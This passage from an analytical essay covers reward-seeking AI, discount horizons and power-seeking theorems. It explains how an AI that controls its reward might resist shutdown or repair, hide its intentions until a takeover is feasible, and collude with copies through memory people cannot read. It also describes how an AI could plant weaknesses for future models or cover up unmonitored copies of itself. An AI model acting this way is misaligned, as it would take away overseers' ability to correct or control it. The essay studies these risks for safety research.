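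A small example shows how this depends on γ. Suppose every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2 at any γ. An agent in the right-hand room can choose between two states and stay in either, so its power is 2/3 at any γ. In the left-hand room, the agent can stay in its current state or visit the neighbouring one, but it must then come back. Its power is 2/3 when γ is close to 0, because only the next state matters then. As γ approaches 1, its power falls to 0.58, because a patient agent cares about where it can stay.

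Some of the paper's theorems hold at every γ. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the first state has more power in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second does. Under some further conditions, a similar result holds for which action is optimal. But few environments have the exact symmetries that these theorems require.

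The more general results, including the one about avoiding shutdown, are for agents that maximise average reward, which is the limit γ = 1. Turner and colleagues show that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. Their best-known claim, that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture. They also give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

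A related theorem by Krakovna and Kramár concerns an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or go elsewhere. In any learned reward function that favours shutdown, one can swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, shutdown is then no longer the best choice. If the agent was equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, resistance to shutdown should be common. Thorstad rejects that assumption because models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

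In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad similarly objects to Turner and colleagues that how an agent would behave if somebody shuffled its values is weak evidence of how it will behave with the values it has. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. So either developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad adds that Turner and colleagues' notion of power also covers an agent that wants to be in a good position to help people.

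These objections matter for estimating how many AI systems would resist shutdown, but much less for an AI already known to be a reward-seeker. It receives reward while it controls the mechanism and none afterwards, so we can apply the formula for V without counting other goals.

Turner and Tadepalli point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, a caveat that applies to both approaches. At γ = 0.99 per second, removing the hazard would raise the value of the AI's future by less than three parts in a million, and a model that makes slightly imperfect choices might never act on so small a gain. At γ = 0.999999 per hour, removing the hazard would multiply that value by about 100, and even a poor planner would probably notice a gain that large.

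## An AI that values an unbounded future, or whose discounting changes

An AI that discounts at a constant rate never values its seized reward at more than 1/(1 − γ) hours' worth, however safe it makes itself. Without discounting, there is no such limit. The best-known arguments that an AI would defend its reward indefinitely concern agents that don't discount.

### The case for defence without end

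In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which acts to make it as high as possible. So far, the agent's reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent has no strong built-in convictions about which number determines its reward, so it takes both possibilities seriously. They also assume that it is rational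 enough to test them if the test puts little reward at risk. It can do this by holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so from then on it tries to control what the camera sees.

The agent wants the camera to see a 1 forever, so seeing it once is not enough. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people could damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make this less likely. Cohen and Hutter also assume that an agent could gain this much power, and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest. Under these assumptions, the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and leave them none.

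*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. It compares such a system to a bear that learned tricks for fish as a cub and is now strong enough to take the fish from its trainer's hands. A capable AI could work out that each of its past successes ended with a high number in some memory location. If it could write to that location, it would get the maximum reward at every step, even when it can't do what people ask. Since training maximises the sum of rewards "from now to the end of times", the best policy also stops people from switching the computer off and secures electricity and spare parts, which could mean controlling much of the economy. The AI hides its intentions until it has a workable plan for a takeover.

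Part of this conclusion doesn't require an unbounded future. Even an AI with a four-day horizon would take the world's energy if it could do so with no risk and no loss of reward. The horizon matters when taking the energy is dangerous or requires years of work that would otherwise have earned reward.

### Whether training adds up reward to the end of time

Developers of language models mostly don't train them this way, since they usually give one score at the end of an episode that lasts hours at most. Bengio and colleagues themselves first describe training as maximising a sum of "(discounted)" rewards, and discounting makes a large difference. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per hour, the sum has no end date, but 99% of its weight falls within the first 19 days.

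Bengio and colleagues point out that a trained agent keeps acting to get the rewards it learned to expect, even if they never come in deployment. This concerns what the agent seeks and doesn't establish how far ahead it looks. They also call tampering the uniquely correct way for the AI to generalise, because control of the memory location is what actually determined its past rewards. By that standard, an AI trained on episodes generalises correctly if it ignores rewards after the episode ends, since those never affected its updates. They cite experiments in which frontier models tampered with their rewards in weak and contrived ways, but these don't show how far ahead the models look, because a model with a one-hour horizon would also tamper.

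The argument for indefinite defence therefore holds only if the model has come to care about reward beyond the episode, or if it was trained differently, for example on a task without an end and with γ very close to 1. Cohen and Hutter seem to accept that the horizon matters. They suggest a possible ban on agents that use a lot of computing power to plan far ahead and that operate around people. Cohen and colleagues also discuss myopia as a way to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about it.

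### Adding up reward without a discount

At γ = 1, the AI in the numerical example values its future at

V = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + ... = 1/h

With a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the AI can expect 10,000 hours of reward. Cutting the hazard to 1 in 100,000 raises this to 100,000 hours, so the AI would accept up to a 90% risk of immediate ruin to make the cut. It would accept the same risk for each further tenfold cut. If ten times as much energy always cut the hazard tenfold, the AI would always have a reason to get more.

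An AI with an unbounded horizon may be much more likely to ruin itself quickly than one with a horizon of a few weeks. Suppose it can take a series of gambles, each with an 89% risk of ruin and each cutting the hazard to a tenth if it survives. Every gamble multiplies its expected total by 1.1, so the AI takes them all. Ten gambles raise its expected total from 10,000 hours to about 26,000, but its chance of surviving all ten is about 1 in 4 billion.

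If the AI can remove the hazard completely, its expected total reward is infinite, even if the attempt has a 99% chance of failing. A plan with a 1% chance of keeping the reward forever then has the same expected total as one with a 99% chance, so the AI needs some other way to rank them.

An AI that values an unbounded future might naturally prefer the plan with the better chance of lasting for ever, which can make it wait before acting. Suppose it faces a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per hour that a successful takeover would remove, and t hours of preparation reduce the takeover's chance of failure to 1/(t + 1). Its overall chance of success peaks at 98% after about 100 hours, so it would act then. If there were no hazard during preparation, one more hour would always improve its chances, so it would never act.

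In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter finds the same problem with a one-time reward that grows the longer the agent waits. An undiscounted agent with a known lifetime collects the reward at the last step, and one that lives forever never collects it. An AI that doesn't discount could therefore put off a takeover for a long time, as Bengio and colleagues expect, but it would act sooner if people threatened its reward.

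### Average reward

Another way to avoid infinite sums is to divide by time. The average reward of a plan is the limit of its total reward over the first m hours, divided by m, as m grows. A reward of 1 per hour that lasts for ever has an average of 1. But if the hazard always stays above some fixed level, however small, the AI eventually loses its reward, and the endless hours without reward bring the average down to 0. This happens whether the AI guards its reward for a billion years or destroys itself this afternoon. An AI that maximizes average reward is therefore indifferent between all its plans if none of them can bring the hazard below that level.

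If one plan offers any chance of keeping the reward for ever, the AI is no longer indifferent. The plan's average reward then equals that chance, so the AI would give up a guaranteed million years of reward for a one-in-a-million chance of permanent safety. The AI can have such a chance even if the hazard never reaches zero, as long as it falls fast enough. If the hazard starts at 1 in 10,000 per hour and the AI cuts it to a tenth of its previous level every year, the AI has a 38% chance of never losing its reward. An average-reward AI might therefore do nothing to protect its reward or risk all of it, depending on whether it believes that permanent safety is physically possible.

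A delay that carries no risk also doesn't affect an agent's average reward over an infinite future. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that an agent can do anything for the first k steps, then switch to the best policy, and get the same average as if it had followed that policy from the start. An AI that maximized this average and was sure it could secure its reward equally well a thousand years from now would have no reason to start today.

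### Impatient now, patient about later

GPT-4o's choices about money roughly followed a hyperbolic curve, which gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. These weights shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit. At k = 0.005 per day, which is at the upper end of the range measured in language models' answers, the first year of safe reward is worth about 210 days of immediate reward, the first ten years 590 days, the first thousand years 1,500 days and the first million years 2,900 days.

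An AI that discounts hyperbolically is therefore impatient now but still values an unbounded future. It would accept any risk short of certain ruin to remove the hazard completely, and it has the same trouble ranking plans that might last forever. It would accept less risk if it could only reduce the hazard. The table gives the largest immediate risk of ruin that each AI would accept to cut the hazard tenfold.

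| Hazard per hour, before and after | No discounting | Hyperbolic, k = 0.005 per day | Constant rate, 14-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 64% | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 90% | 45% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 90% | 32% | 0.9% |

An AI that discounts at a constant rate soon has little reason to take further risks to protect its reward. If it discounts hyperbolically, its reason to take risks also weakens, but so slowly that it would still accept large risks long after it had secured its reward for a human lifetime.

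Lattimore and Hutter avoid infinite sums by considering only environments in which expected rewards die away. This condition holds here if the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero. Raising 1 + kt to a power slightly above 1 also makes the sum finite, and it changes the agent's behaviour little.

The hyperbolic AI may also disagree with its own later decisions. Suppose that protecting the reward requires maintenance that gives up 100 units of reward on one day to save 110 units on the next. An AI with k = 0.2 per day won't do this today, because 110 units tomorrow are worth only 92 now. But it favours doing the same maintenance in 30 days, because today it values that sacrifice at 14.3 units and the saving at 15.3. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people show the same reversal, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

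If the AI doesn't foresee its change of mind, it may keep planning to start the maintenance next week and never start. If it does foresee the change, it has a reason to bind its later self. It would sacrifice up to about 1 unit now for a machine that does the maintenance in 30 days, whether or not the AI still wants it done. Because an AI that discounts hyperbolically is more patient about the future than about the present, such commitments would usually lead to more defence than its day-to-day choices.

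Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent that knows its discounting will change as a series of players in a game, one for each time step. They prove that at least one plan always exists from which no player would want to deviate alone. The agent that looks two steps ahead waits forever for the growing reward in their example only because it expects to follow its plan to collect later. If it knows that it will abandon such plans, it collects at the first or second step. Collecting at the first step and collecting at the second are both stable plans, and in general the theory doesn't determine which stable plan an agent will follow.

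### A horizon that grows with age

An AI's horizon could also lengthen as it gets older. Hutter considers an agent that weights the reward at step i of its life by 1/(i(i + 1)). At age n, half of the remaining weight falls on the next n steps, so an agent that has run for a day looks about a day ahead, and one that has run for ten years looks about ten years ahead. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a timescale in advance, and says that people seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived.

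In the numerical example, this AI's drive to defend its reward grows with time. If it counts its age in hours, the largest risk it would accept to remove a hazard of 1 in 10,000 is 1.3% when it is a day old, 57% after a year, 91% after ten years and 99% after a century. The same figure falls towards zero for an AI with a fixed endpoint and stays constant for one with a constant discount rate. Developers who measured the growing figure in the first week would badly underestimate what the AI would do later. The growth depends on what counts as the AI's age, however, and if each new session resets that age, the horizon stays short.

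The young AI doesn't object to the risks it will take later. According to Lattimore and Hutter, an agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if, at any later time, its weights for the remaining dates are all the same multiple of the weights it originally gave them. Hutter's agent and an AI with a fixed endpoint both meet this condition because each date has a fixed weight, and the passage of time only removes dates. Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent that changes its plans loses, judged by its original weights, no more than the sum of the changes in those weights, so rounding errors can't cause serious procrastination.

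Hutter also proves that as an agent gets older, the value of its discounted future and its long-run average reward approach the same number, provided that each approaches a number. This holds for any discount weights that never rise and have a finite sum. With a constant discount rate, the value may never settle. If rewards come as one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average approaches 1/2, but the discounted value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. For the agent whose horizon grows with its age, the value approaches 1/2, so that agent eventually judges such a future much as an average-reward agent would.

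Simulations of these agents are scarce. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues let agents choose between 4 units of reward at every step and 1,000 units at every sixth step. An agent whose horizon grew with its age took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then switched back and forth, and finally took only the large ones. It earned 15,412 units in 200 steps, compared with 33,000 for a consistently far-sighted policy and 792 for a short-sighted one. The agent that kept putting off the delayed reward was hyperbolic, with k = 1.8 per step.

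The theory predicts both patterns for suitable settings, but not for the published ones. With the stated weights, the ageing agent should value the first large reward at about 160 units and the small ones it would miss at about 10, so it should be far-sighted from the start. The hyperbolic agent should also choose the large reward at once. The paper reports far-sighted behaviour only for k above 1.8, although a larger k should make an agent less patient. The planning algorithm or a misprint may explain the mismatch. The newer theory in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) doesn't cover a horizon that grows with age, because it extends its results only to discounts that shrink faster than at a constant rate.

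### Agents that can delude themselves

An AI that has taken over its reward signal can defend it only if it can still detect threats. Ring and Orseau compare several agents with access to their delusion box. The reward-seeking agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.8 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is 83% sure. It only has to overwrite the reward, so it can keep observing the world.

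Another of their agents has the goal of predicting its inputs correctly. It too would use the box, feeding itself a sequence that is easy to predict, but this hides the outside world, including threats it needs to know about to live longer. Learning about those threats means making prediction errors. Ring and Orseau expect that it may find the box "quite appealing" anyway. An agent with a goal defined by its observations has a similar conflict, and might look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before deluding itself. An agent that seeks knowledge also tries to survive, but it alone avoids constant use of the box, because false inputs teach it nothing about the outside world.

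An AI that wants a high reward number is well placed to defend it, while one that wants to see pleasant things may blind itself to threats. Even the agent that Ring and Orseau designed purely to survive can fail to learn that a danger has passed, because it may keep avoiding any experiment that once seemed likely to lead to changes in its code.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) shows a small simulated agent that wireheads and then becomes passive. The agent searches a grid for a source of reward until a tile that would let it modify itself comes within its planning horizon of six steps. It then goes straight to the tile, after which every observation gives the maximum reward. The agent no longer has any incentive to do anything useful, because "every action is bliss". This is a clear case of quiescence, but nothing in the grid can take the reward away, so the agent has nothing to defend.

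### The value of death

The numerical example assumes that the AI gets 0 units per hour after it loses its reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that much can depend on this assumption. AIXI, the idealised agent that Ring and Orseau started from, considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, including some in which its observations stop. Its probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, and prove that the agent treats death exactly like a state in which it gets a reward of 0 for ever.

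If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If the developer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best outcome, and the agent chooses certain death whenever it can, as long as life brings only negative rewards. Such a shift normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0.

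On the second scale, an AI that has seized its reward earns the maximum of 0, the same as if it were shut down, so it has no reason to prevent a shutdown. But if engineers repaired the reward mechanism, the AI would go back to earning −0.2 per hour, which is worse than being shut down. It would resist the repair, and if it couldn't prevent it, it would prefer to be shut down. Whether an AI defends its reward can therefore depend on how it values what would replace that reward, even if its horizon is unbounded.

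Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent capable enough to be dangerous would destroy itself. They recognise that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk, and that developers would have to give it a relatively safe way to die. A later paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), finds no strong arguments that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. The missing probability could instead be a defect in the agent's predictions, in which case we can infer little from the value of 0 about how an AI would regard being switched off. Language models don't make predictions this way, so the value they place on shutdown depends on what they learned.

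Martin and colleagues also show that an agent like AIXI becomes more and more confident that it is safe. It can never observe its own death, so every danger it survives counts as evidence that there was no danger. Suppose an AI with a 14-month horizon initially considers a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per hour and no hazard equally likely. It would accept a 25% risk to remove the possible hazard. After 14 months of undisturbed reward it would accept 13%, and after five years only 0.6%. This could lead an AI without a fixed endpoint to gradually stop defending its reward, though a real AI could also learn about threats from what happens to other systems.

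This only works for dangers the agent exposes itself to. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, the agent can always choose a safe action or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence about whether jumping would kill it, and it may go on thinking that it would. Similarly, an AI that has guarded its reward from the start never finds out what would happen if it stopped, so its survival gives it no reason to stop.

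## How short-horizon agents can come to act for the long term

An AI that counts only the reward of the current hour or episode should stop guarding its reward once that reward is safe. Before relying on this, a developer needs to check how the AI reasons as well as how far ahead it cares. It could still act for the long term if it treats its own choice as evidence about what its earlier selves did, loses track of what time it is, or expects a reward from somebody who doesn't yet hold power. Its motives might also change, and a short-term motive that is already satisfied does little to prevent that.

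### Cooperation between time steps

Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, describe an agent that can press a button in each episode. Pressing it adds 1 to the current episode's reward and takes 10 from the next one's. The agent wants reward only for the current episode. That reward depends on its own choice and on what the agent in the previous episode did.

| | Previous agent pressed | Previous agent refrained |
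|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | 1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Whatever the previous agent did, pressing is better by 1. An agent that considers only what its action causes will therefore press every time.

But suppose the agent expects all the agents in the series to reason exactly as it does. Then its predecessor presumably made the same choice, so the agent gets −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. Refraining looks better, even though the agent cares nothing for its successor. This reasoning is called superrationality, and it requires no communication between the agents. The agent also doesn't need to be certain that its predecessor made the same choice. If it thinks the probability of this is q, pressing is worth 1 − 10q and refraining is worth 10q − 10, so it refrains whenever q is above 55%.

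Xu and Hubinger are concerned about deception in training, where a model behaves well now so that later versions can do as they like. The same reasoning is less likely to make an AI guard a reward it already controls. In the numerical example, suppose the AI cares only about the current hour and can give up a share c of that hour's reward to cancel the next hour's hazard of 1 in 10,000. It would benefit if its earlier selves had done this. But it can see that it still has its reward, so it knows the hazard hasn't occurred. Whether its earlier selves cancelled the hazard or were just lucky makes no difference to this hour's reward, so the AI keeps its full reward instead of giving up c.

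To keep guarding, the AI would have to ignore that knowledge and follow the policy that would have looked best in advance, as agents that use updateless decision theory do. If it never guards, it still has its reward after k hours with probability 0.9999^k. If it always guards, it gets 1 − c for certain. Such an AI would therefore give up as much as 0.24% of its hourly reward after a day and 58% after a year. It would increasingly resemble an AI with a long horizon, even though it still cared about only a single hour.

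Xu and Hubinger give a stranger example of the same kind of reasoning. An agent has two buttons. "STOP" gives it 1 unit and ends everything. "DEFERENCE" takes 1 unit from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. The agent might press DEFERENCE, even though it already exists and STOP seems better for it, because its past self may have simulated it to decide whether to let it exist, and it can't tell whether it is the simulation. A past self might also predict the choice without simulating anything, so the problem could arise quite widely. An AI that had just gained control might defer in this way to the aims of the versions before it, particularly if it gave up little by doing so. It would then defend its position only if those versions had wanted it to.

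Cooperation probably matters more before the AI seizes control, because an AI with short episodes may be unable to do so by itself. The extreme case is an AI that cares only about the return on its current action, because once in control it has no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that helped it get there. Redwood Research identifies this as Parfit's hitchhiker, a known problem in decision theory. A driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the man will pay him once they reach town. Once there, the man has no reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert.

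Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring. Once the AI controlled the reward system, it could reward the earlier actions with almost no sacrifice, so even a slight regard for them, or a habit of making mutually beneficial deals that require little of it, would be enough. There is also a free-rider problem, since each action runs its own risk of getting caught while all of them share the gains. The actions in control could try to reward each helper according to its contribution, but they might misjudge the contributions. These considerations all affect whether the AI seizes the reward system. Once it has, it can give the helpers all the reward they are owed at once, and if nobody can undo this, it has no further reason to act.

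### Not knowing what time it is

In another version of the button example, pressing still gives the agent 1 unit, but takes 10 units from every agent at a time step after 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 500 presses, because only later agents lose units. If the agent doesn't know the time and assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p units, so it refrains if p is above 10%. An agent that considers itself equally likely to be at any step of a run would refrain if the run had at least 1,112 steps.

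In this argument, the agent refrains because it may itself be one of those who lose, so it doesn't have to believe anything about how its predecessors reason.

Xu and Hubinger make a similar point with a game between two short-sighted players. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping the players' actions before scoring them. If one cooperates and the other defects, each then gets 0.5 on average. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, since it yields 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector. Any chance of a swap above one in three is enough. Each player cooperates because a swap could make it the victim of its own defection, even though it is no less selfish or more patient than before.

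Once an AI has seized control of its reward, uncertainty about the time matters only for threats that are due at a particular time. A precaution that protects later hours can't help the hour in which the AI takes it, even if the AI doesn't know which hour it is. But suppose engineers will inspect the machine during one hour this week, and the AI can block them at any moment. An AI that cares only about the current hour and knows the time will take precautions only during the hour of the inspection. An AI without a clock assigns a 1 in 168 chance to the current hour being that hour, so it would give up as much as 0.6% of its reward in every hour to stay ready. If it never finds out that the inspection date has passed, it may go on doing so indefinitely.

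An AI that controls its own machine can usually look up the date, so this kind of defence would last only if the AI distrusted its clock or started each hour from the same saved state. The more realistic case comes earlier, when a model can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. It might then hide its aims because it would gain more from deceiving people in one situation than it would lose in the other.

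### Rewards from whoever ends up in power

A short-horizon AI might also act for somebody who will only be able to reward it later. Redwood Research made this argument in a February 2026 post on whether reward-seekers would respond to distant incentives, and called it plausible but quite uncertain. Whoever ends up in power, whether people or another AI, will probably be willing to use a few resources to influence how AIs behaved earlier, because giving reward takes so few. They could look through old records and reward the AIs that helped them. If today's AIs expect this and doubt that their developers will be the ones in power, they may start working for the likely winner without receiving any message from it.

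In a simpler case, one copy of an AI has larger ambitions while many others each want only their own reward. The ambitious copy could promise to reward the others for their help, perhaps by writing to a shared memory store that people can't read. The promise would be credible as long as a takeover looked feasible.

According to *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* (2026), such an AI would need to understand its situation very well, work out who might control its reward in future and what they want, weigh the later reward against the immediate one, and care about reward beyond the current episode. The last condition seems to rule out an on-episode reward-seeker, unless the distant party can revise the reward for the current episode.

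But a future power could get around the condition by running many simulations of the AI's present situation and immediately rewarding the simulated AIs for doing what it wants. An AI that expected this couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of the simulations, where the reward would arrive within the current episode. Redwood Research credits Carlsmith with a speculative version of this idea, in which a myopic AI believes that a future AI has already taken over and is simulating it.

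The less reward the AI would lose in reality by doing what the distant party wants, the less likely it has to think it is that it's in the simulation. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. In the simulation, the AI gets 1 if it does what the distant party wants and 0 otherwise. In reality, complying lowers its reward by d. The AI will comply if it thinks the probability that it is in the simulation is greater than d/(1 + d). This threshold is about 33% if d is 0.5, and about 1% if d is 0.01.

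An AI that controls its reward gets the maximum whatever it does, so d is 0 and the slightest suspicion can determine its behaviour. This route would end quiescence, but it might not lead the AI to defend its reward. The AI would do whatever it imagined the distant party wanted, which might be guarding the machine, handing it over or staying where it was. If it imagined several possible parties with conflicting wishes, their influence would partly cancel out.

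Before a seizure, the danger is greatest where the stakes are high. Redwood Research notes that many actors would want to sway an AI that is monitoring another AI at a critical moment, and that the monitor may find the situation suspicious anyway. Developers could delete the monitor's transcripts so that nobody could later reward that particular decision, but someone could still simulate it.

### What training selects for

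Training gives a reason to doubt most of these scenarios. A policy gradient method should reinforce pressing the button to get the extra unit, as with Carlsmith's daily gift. A reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that such training also teaches reward-seekers to press STOP and to refuse to pay the driver once they reach town. The reader therefore expects reward-seekers not to collude if their training includes enough such situations.

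That condition is important because training on isolated tasks never tests for cooperation between episodes. A model may know about superrationality from its pretraining text and first apply it when it matters. The button example is a useful test because it lets one episode affect the next, which can reveal a tendency that ordinary training leaves hidden.

The argument can also fail if developers use a method such as Q-learning, or if they select whole policies as well as individual actions, as the outer loops did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

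The reader who commented on Xu and Hubinger's post had two further doubts, one of which concerns simulations. A future power that wants to influence an AI at a critical moment has little reason to reward anything unusual before then, so its wishes would match the developers' throughout training. An AI that secretly believed in such a power would therefore get full reward, and training would not correct the belief. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* likewise argues that training selects against following a distant party when doing so lowers the immediate reward, but that when it does not lower it, even an AI that nobody has tampered with may already be inclined to follow one.

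An agent that refuses to cooperate might also not stay that way. Xu and Hubinger propose what they call a dumb decision theory, under which an agent would always defect against copies of itself, cheat on deals with agents it can't communicate with, never doubt who it is or what time it is, refuse to press DEFERENCE, and never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because agents known to cooperate do better in many situations and a causal agent therefore has a reason to become one.

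A short horizon weakens that reason. An agent that cares only about the present step gains nothing from being trustworthy at the next one, but an agent with a three-hour episode might be able to change itself in the first few minutes and benefit for the rest of the episode.

A second reader doubted that it would be enough for an agent to always think it knows who it is, since the agent could be quite certain that it is in a simulation. The agent would need to hold the much more specific belief that people made it and that no other intelligence had arranged for those people to exist. The reader didn't think developers could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

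Policy gradient training is therefore good evidence that a model won't cooperate in ways that would have lowered its reward in situations like those it trained on. But it is only weak evidence about how an AI would act when it has just gained control of its reward, because very few training runs will have included anything similar.

### When a small long-term goal takes over

An AI that mostly wants reward for the current episode may also care slightly about something further off. Redwood Research thinks this long-term goal is fairly likely to become dominant if the AI spends a long time reflecting on what it wants. A desire to influence the next century gives the AI a reason to preserve that desire, since losing it would make the result less likely, whereas a desire for reward in this episode gives it no reason to make sure it still wants such reward next week. The long-term goal can therefore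 affect what the AI later wants, even if it rarely affects what the AI does today. However, Redwood Research adds that changes in motive also have short- and medium-term effects, so long-term goals may not give the AI the strongest reason to influence those changes.

The two LessWrong researchers who compared types of reward-seeker suggest that reflection could also extend the desire for reward itself beyond the current episode. An AI might decide that the boundary between episodes is arbitrary, or come to sympathise with its other copies. An on-episode reward-seeker might not resist this change if it were gradual, because each step would barely affect its behaviour in the current episode.

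Once an agent's short-term motive is satisfied, a long-term motive can more easily come to guide its behaviour. Redwood Research makes this argument about a deployment influence seeker that has passed its developer's tests and is now in use. It already has nearly all the influence it can get in the near term, so even a small interest in later influence begins to guide its choices. If it gets the chance, it may try to take over the datacentre, the company or the world.

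The same argument applies to an AI that has seized control of its reward. Suppose reward in this episode makes up 99% of what an AI cares about, and a long-term goal makes up 1%. The AI can try to gain lasting control of its datacentre, which would fully achieve the long-term goal, but if it fails, it also loses the episode's reward. Doing nothing is worth 0.99, and an attempt with a probability p of failure is worth 1 − p, so the AI will accept at most a 1% risk of failure. Once it has the episode's reward and nobody can take it back, it loses nothing it cares about by failing. Success is still worth an extra 0.01, so it will accept any risk short of certain failure. If the reward comes hourly, the AI's tolerance for risk rises gradually, because it has less of the episode's reward left to lose.

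This turns quiescence directly into defence, although the AI would be defending its power, not its reward. The calculation assumes that the two motives simply add up and that the AI has no others. Some genuine concern for people could fill the same gap and lead the AI to hand control back. Redwood Research sees a similar risk in proposals to deliberately keep AIs satisfied, since this might strengthen any ambitious goals they have.

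A small long-term goal can do damage before any seizure of control. It won't usually make an AI turn down a large immediate reward, so an honest offer of control over its reward should still expose the AI. But it could lead the AI to plant a weakness that will help future models, if doing so sacrifices almost no reward and is unlikely to be noticed soon. Redwood Research points out that the AI's desire for reward may not deter this, because that desire gives no weight to discovery months later.

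### How a long-term goal could start and spread

When a company runs a model in many separate sessions, only one has to go wrong to cause a problem. If each session has a one-in-a-million chance of adopting an ambitious goal, and the company runs a million sessions a day, there is a 63% chance that at least one adopts such a goal on any given day. Redwood Research lists several ways this could happen besides chance. Somebody may give the model an enormous or impossible task, which seems to bring out bad behaviour in current models. A session that has hidden one mistake may then have to hide the cover-up, so that being discovered becomes steadily worse for it. Or the model may encounter a situation where "reward" means nothing and start to consider what other goals it has.

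The goal could then reach other sessions through memory files, workplace chat channels, shared code or further training. Goals about the distant future spread more easily this way, because almost any of them gives a session a reason to recruit others, while a session whose only goal is its own reward has no such reason. Redwood Research compares this to a period when xAI's chatbot, Grok, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, after an odd trait had spread from its earlier posts. Redwood considers this kind of spread the most plausible way for an AI used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it thinks all such ways are currently implausible.

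Whether the goal spreads widely depends on how many other sessions each affected session converts. If the average is 0.8, a single case leads to about five cases in total before the spread stops. If it is above 1, the number of cases can keep growing until few sessions are left to convert. Developers can lower the average by limiting channels that people can't read and by checking messages between sessions.

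After a seizure, those checks may no longer happen. Suppose the AI with a secured reward runs as a series of one-hour sessions that share a notes file. Most sessions collect their reward and write nothing, because they don't care about the next session. If one session in 5,000 cares about the future, such a session will appear within seven months on average, and it may leave instructions to guard the machine, along with reasons that later sessions find persuasive. A session that cares only about its own hour has no motive to delete the instructions, or to follow them if that would reduce its reward. The instructions therefore matter most if following them barely reduces reward or if they change what later sessions want.

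Seizing control may itself push an AI toward acting for the long term. Redwood Research considers what an AI might conclude after it has secretly started copies of itself on its developer's computers, outside any monitoring. The AI has already acted against the developer, and it can see two broad futures, in which either people find out while they can still correct it or somebody prevents that. Continuing the cover-up may seem the obvious choice, and the AI now has plenty of unmonitored time to plan it. An AI that has taken over its reward mechanism is in much the same position. An AI that cared only about reward within the current episode would not mind people finding out afterward, so the argument depends on the AI's motives being mixed or unsettled.

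### Whether further training restores a short horizon

Developers who keep training a model while people use it might be able to reverse these changes, because the updates would discourage sessions from giving up their own reward to help others. With a new version every five hours, as at Cursor, a long-term motive that reduces a session's reward might not last long.

However, training can't remove a motive that doesn't reduce reward, and a model that protects its goals may learn to hide the motive instead. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion of spreading goals expects models that learn on the job to become less myopic, because they would obviously think about gaining influence through the learning process. A model may never think of behaving well to protect its goals if its training task looks nothing like real use, but it would easily see the connection if training and use were the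 same activity. The two effects oppose each other, and nobody has measured which is stronger in a large model.

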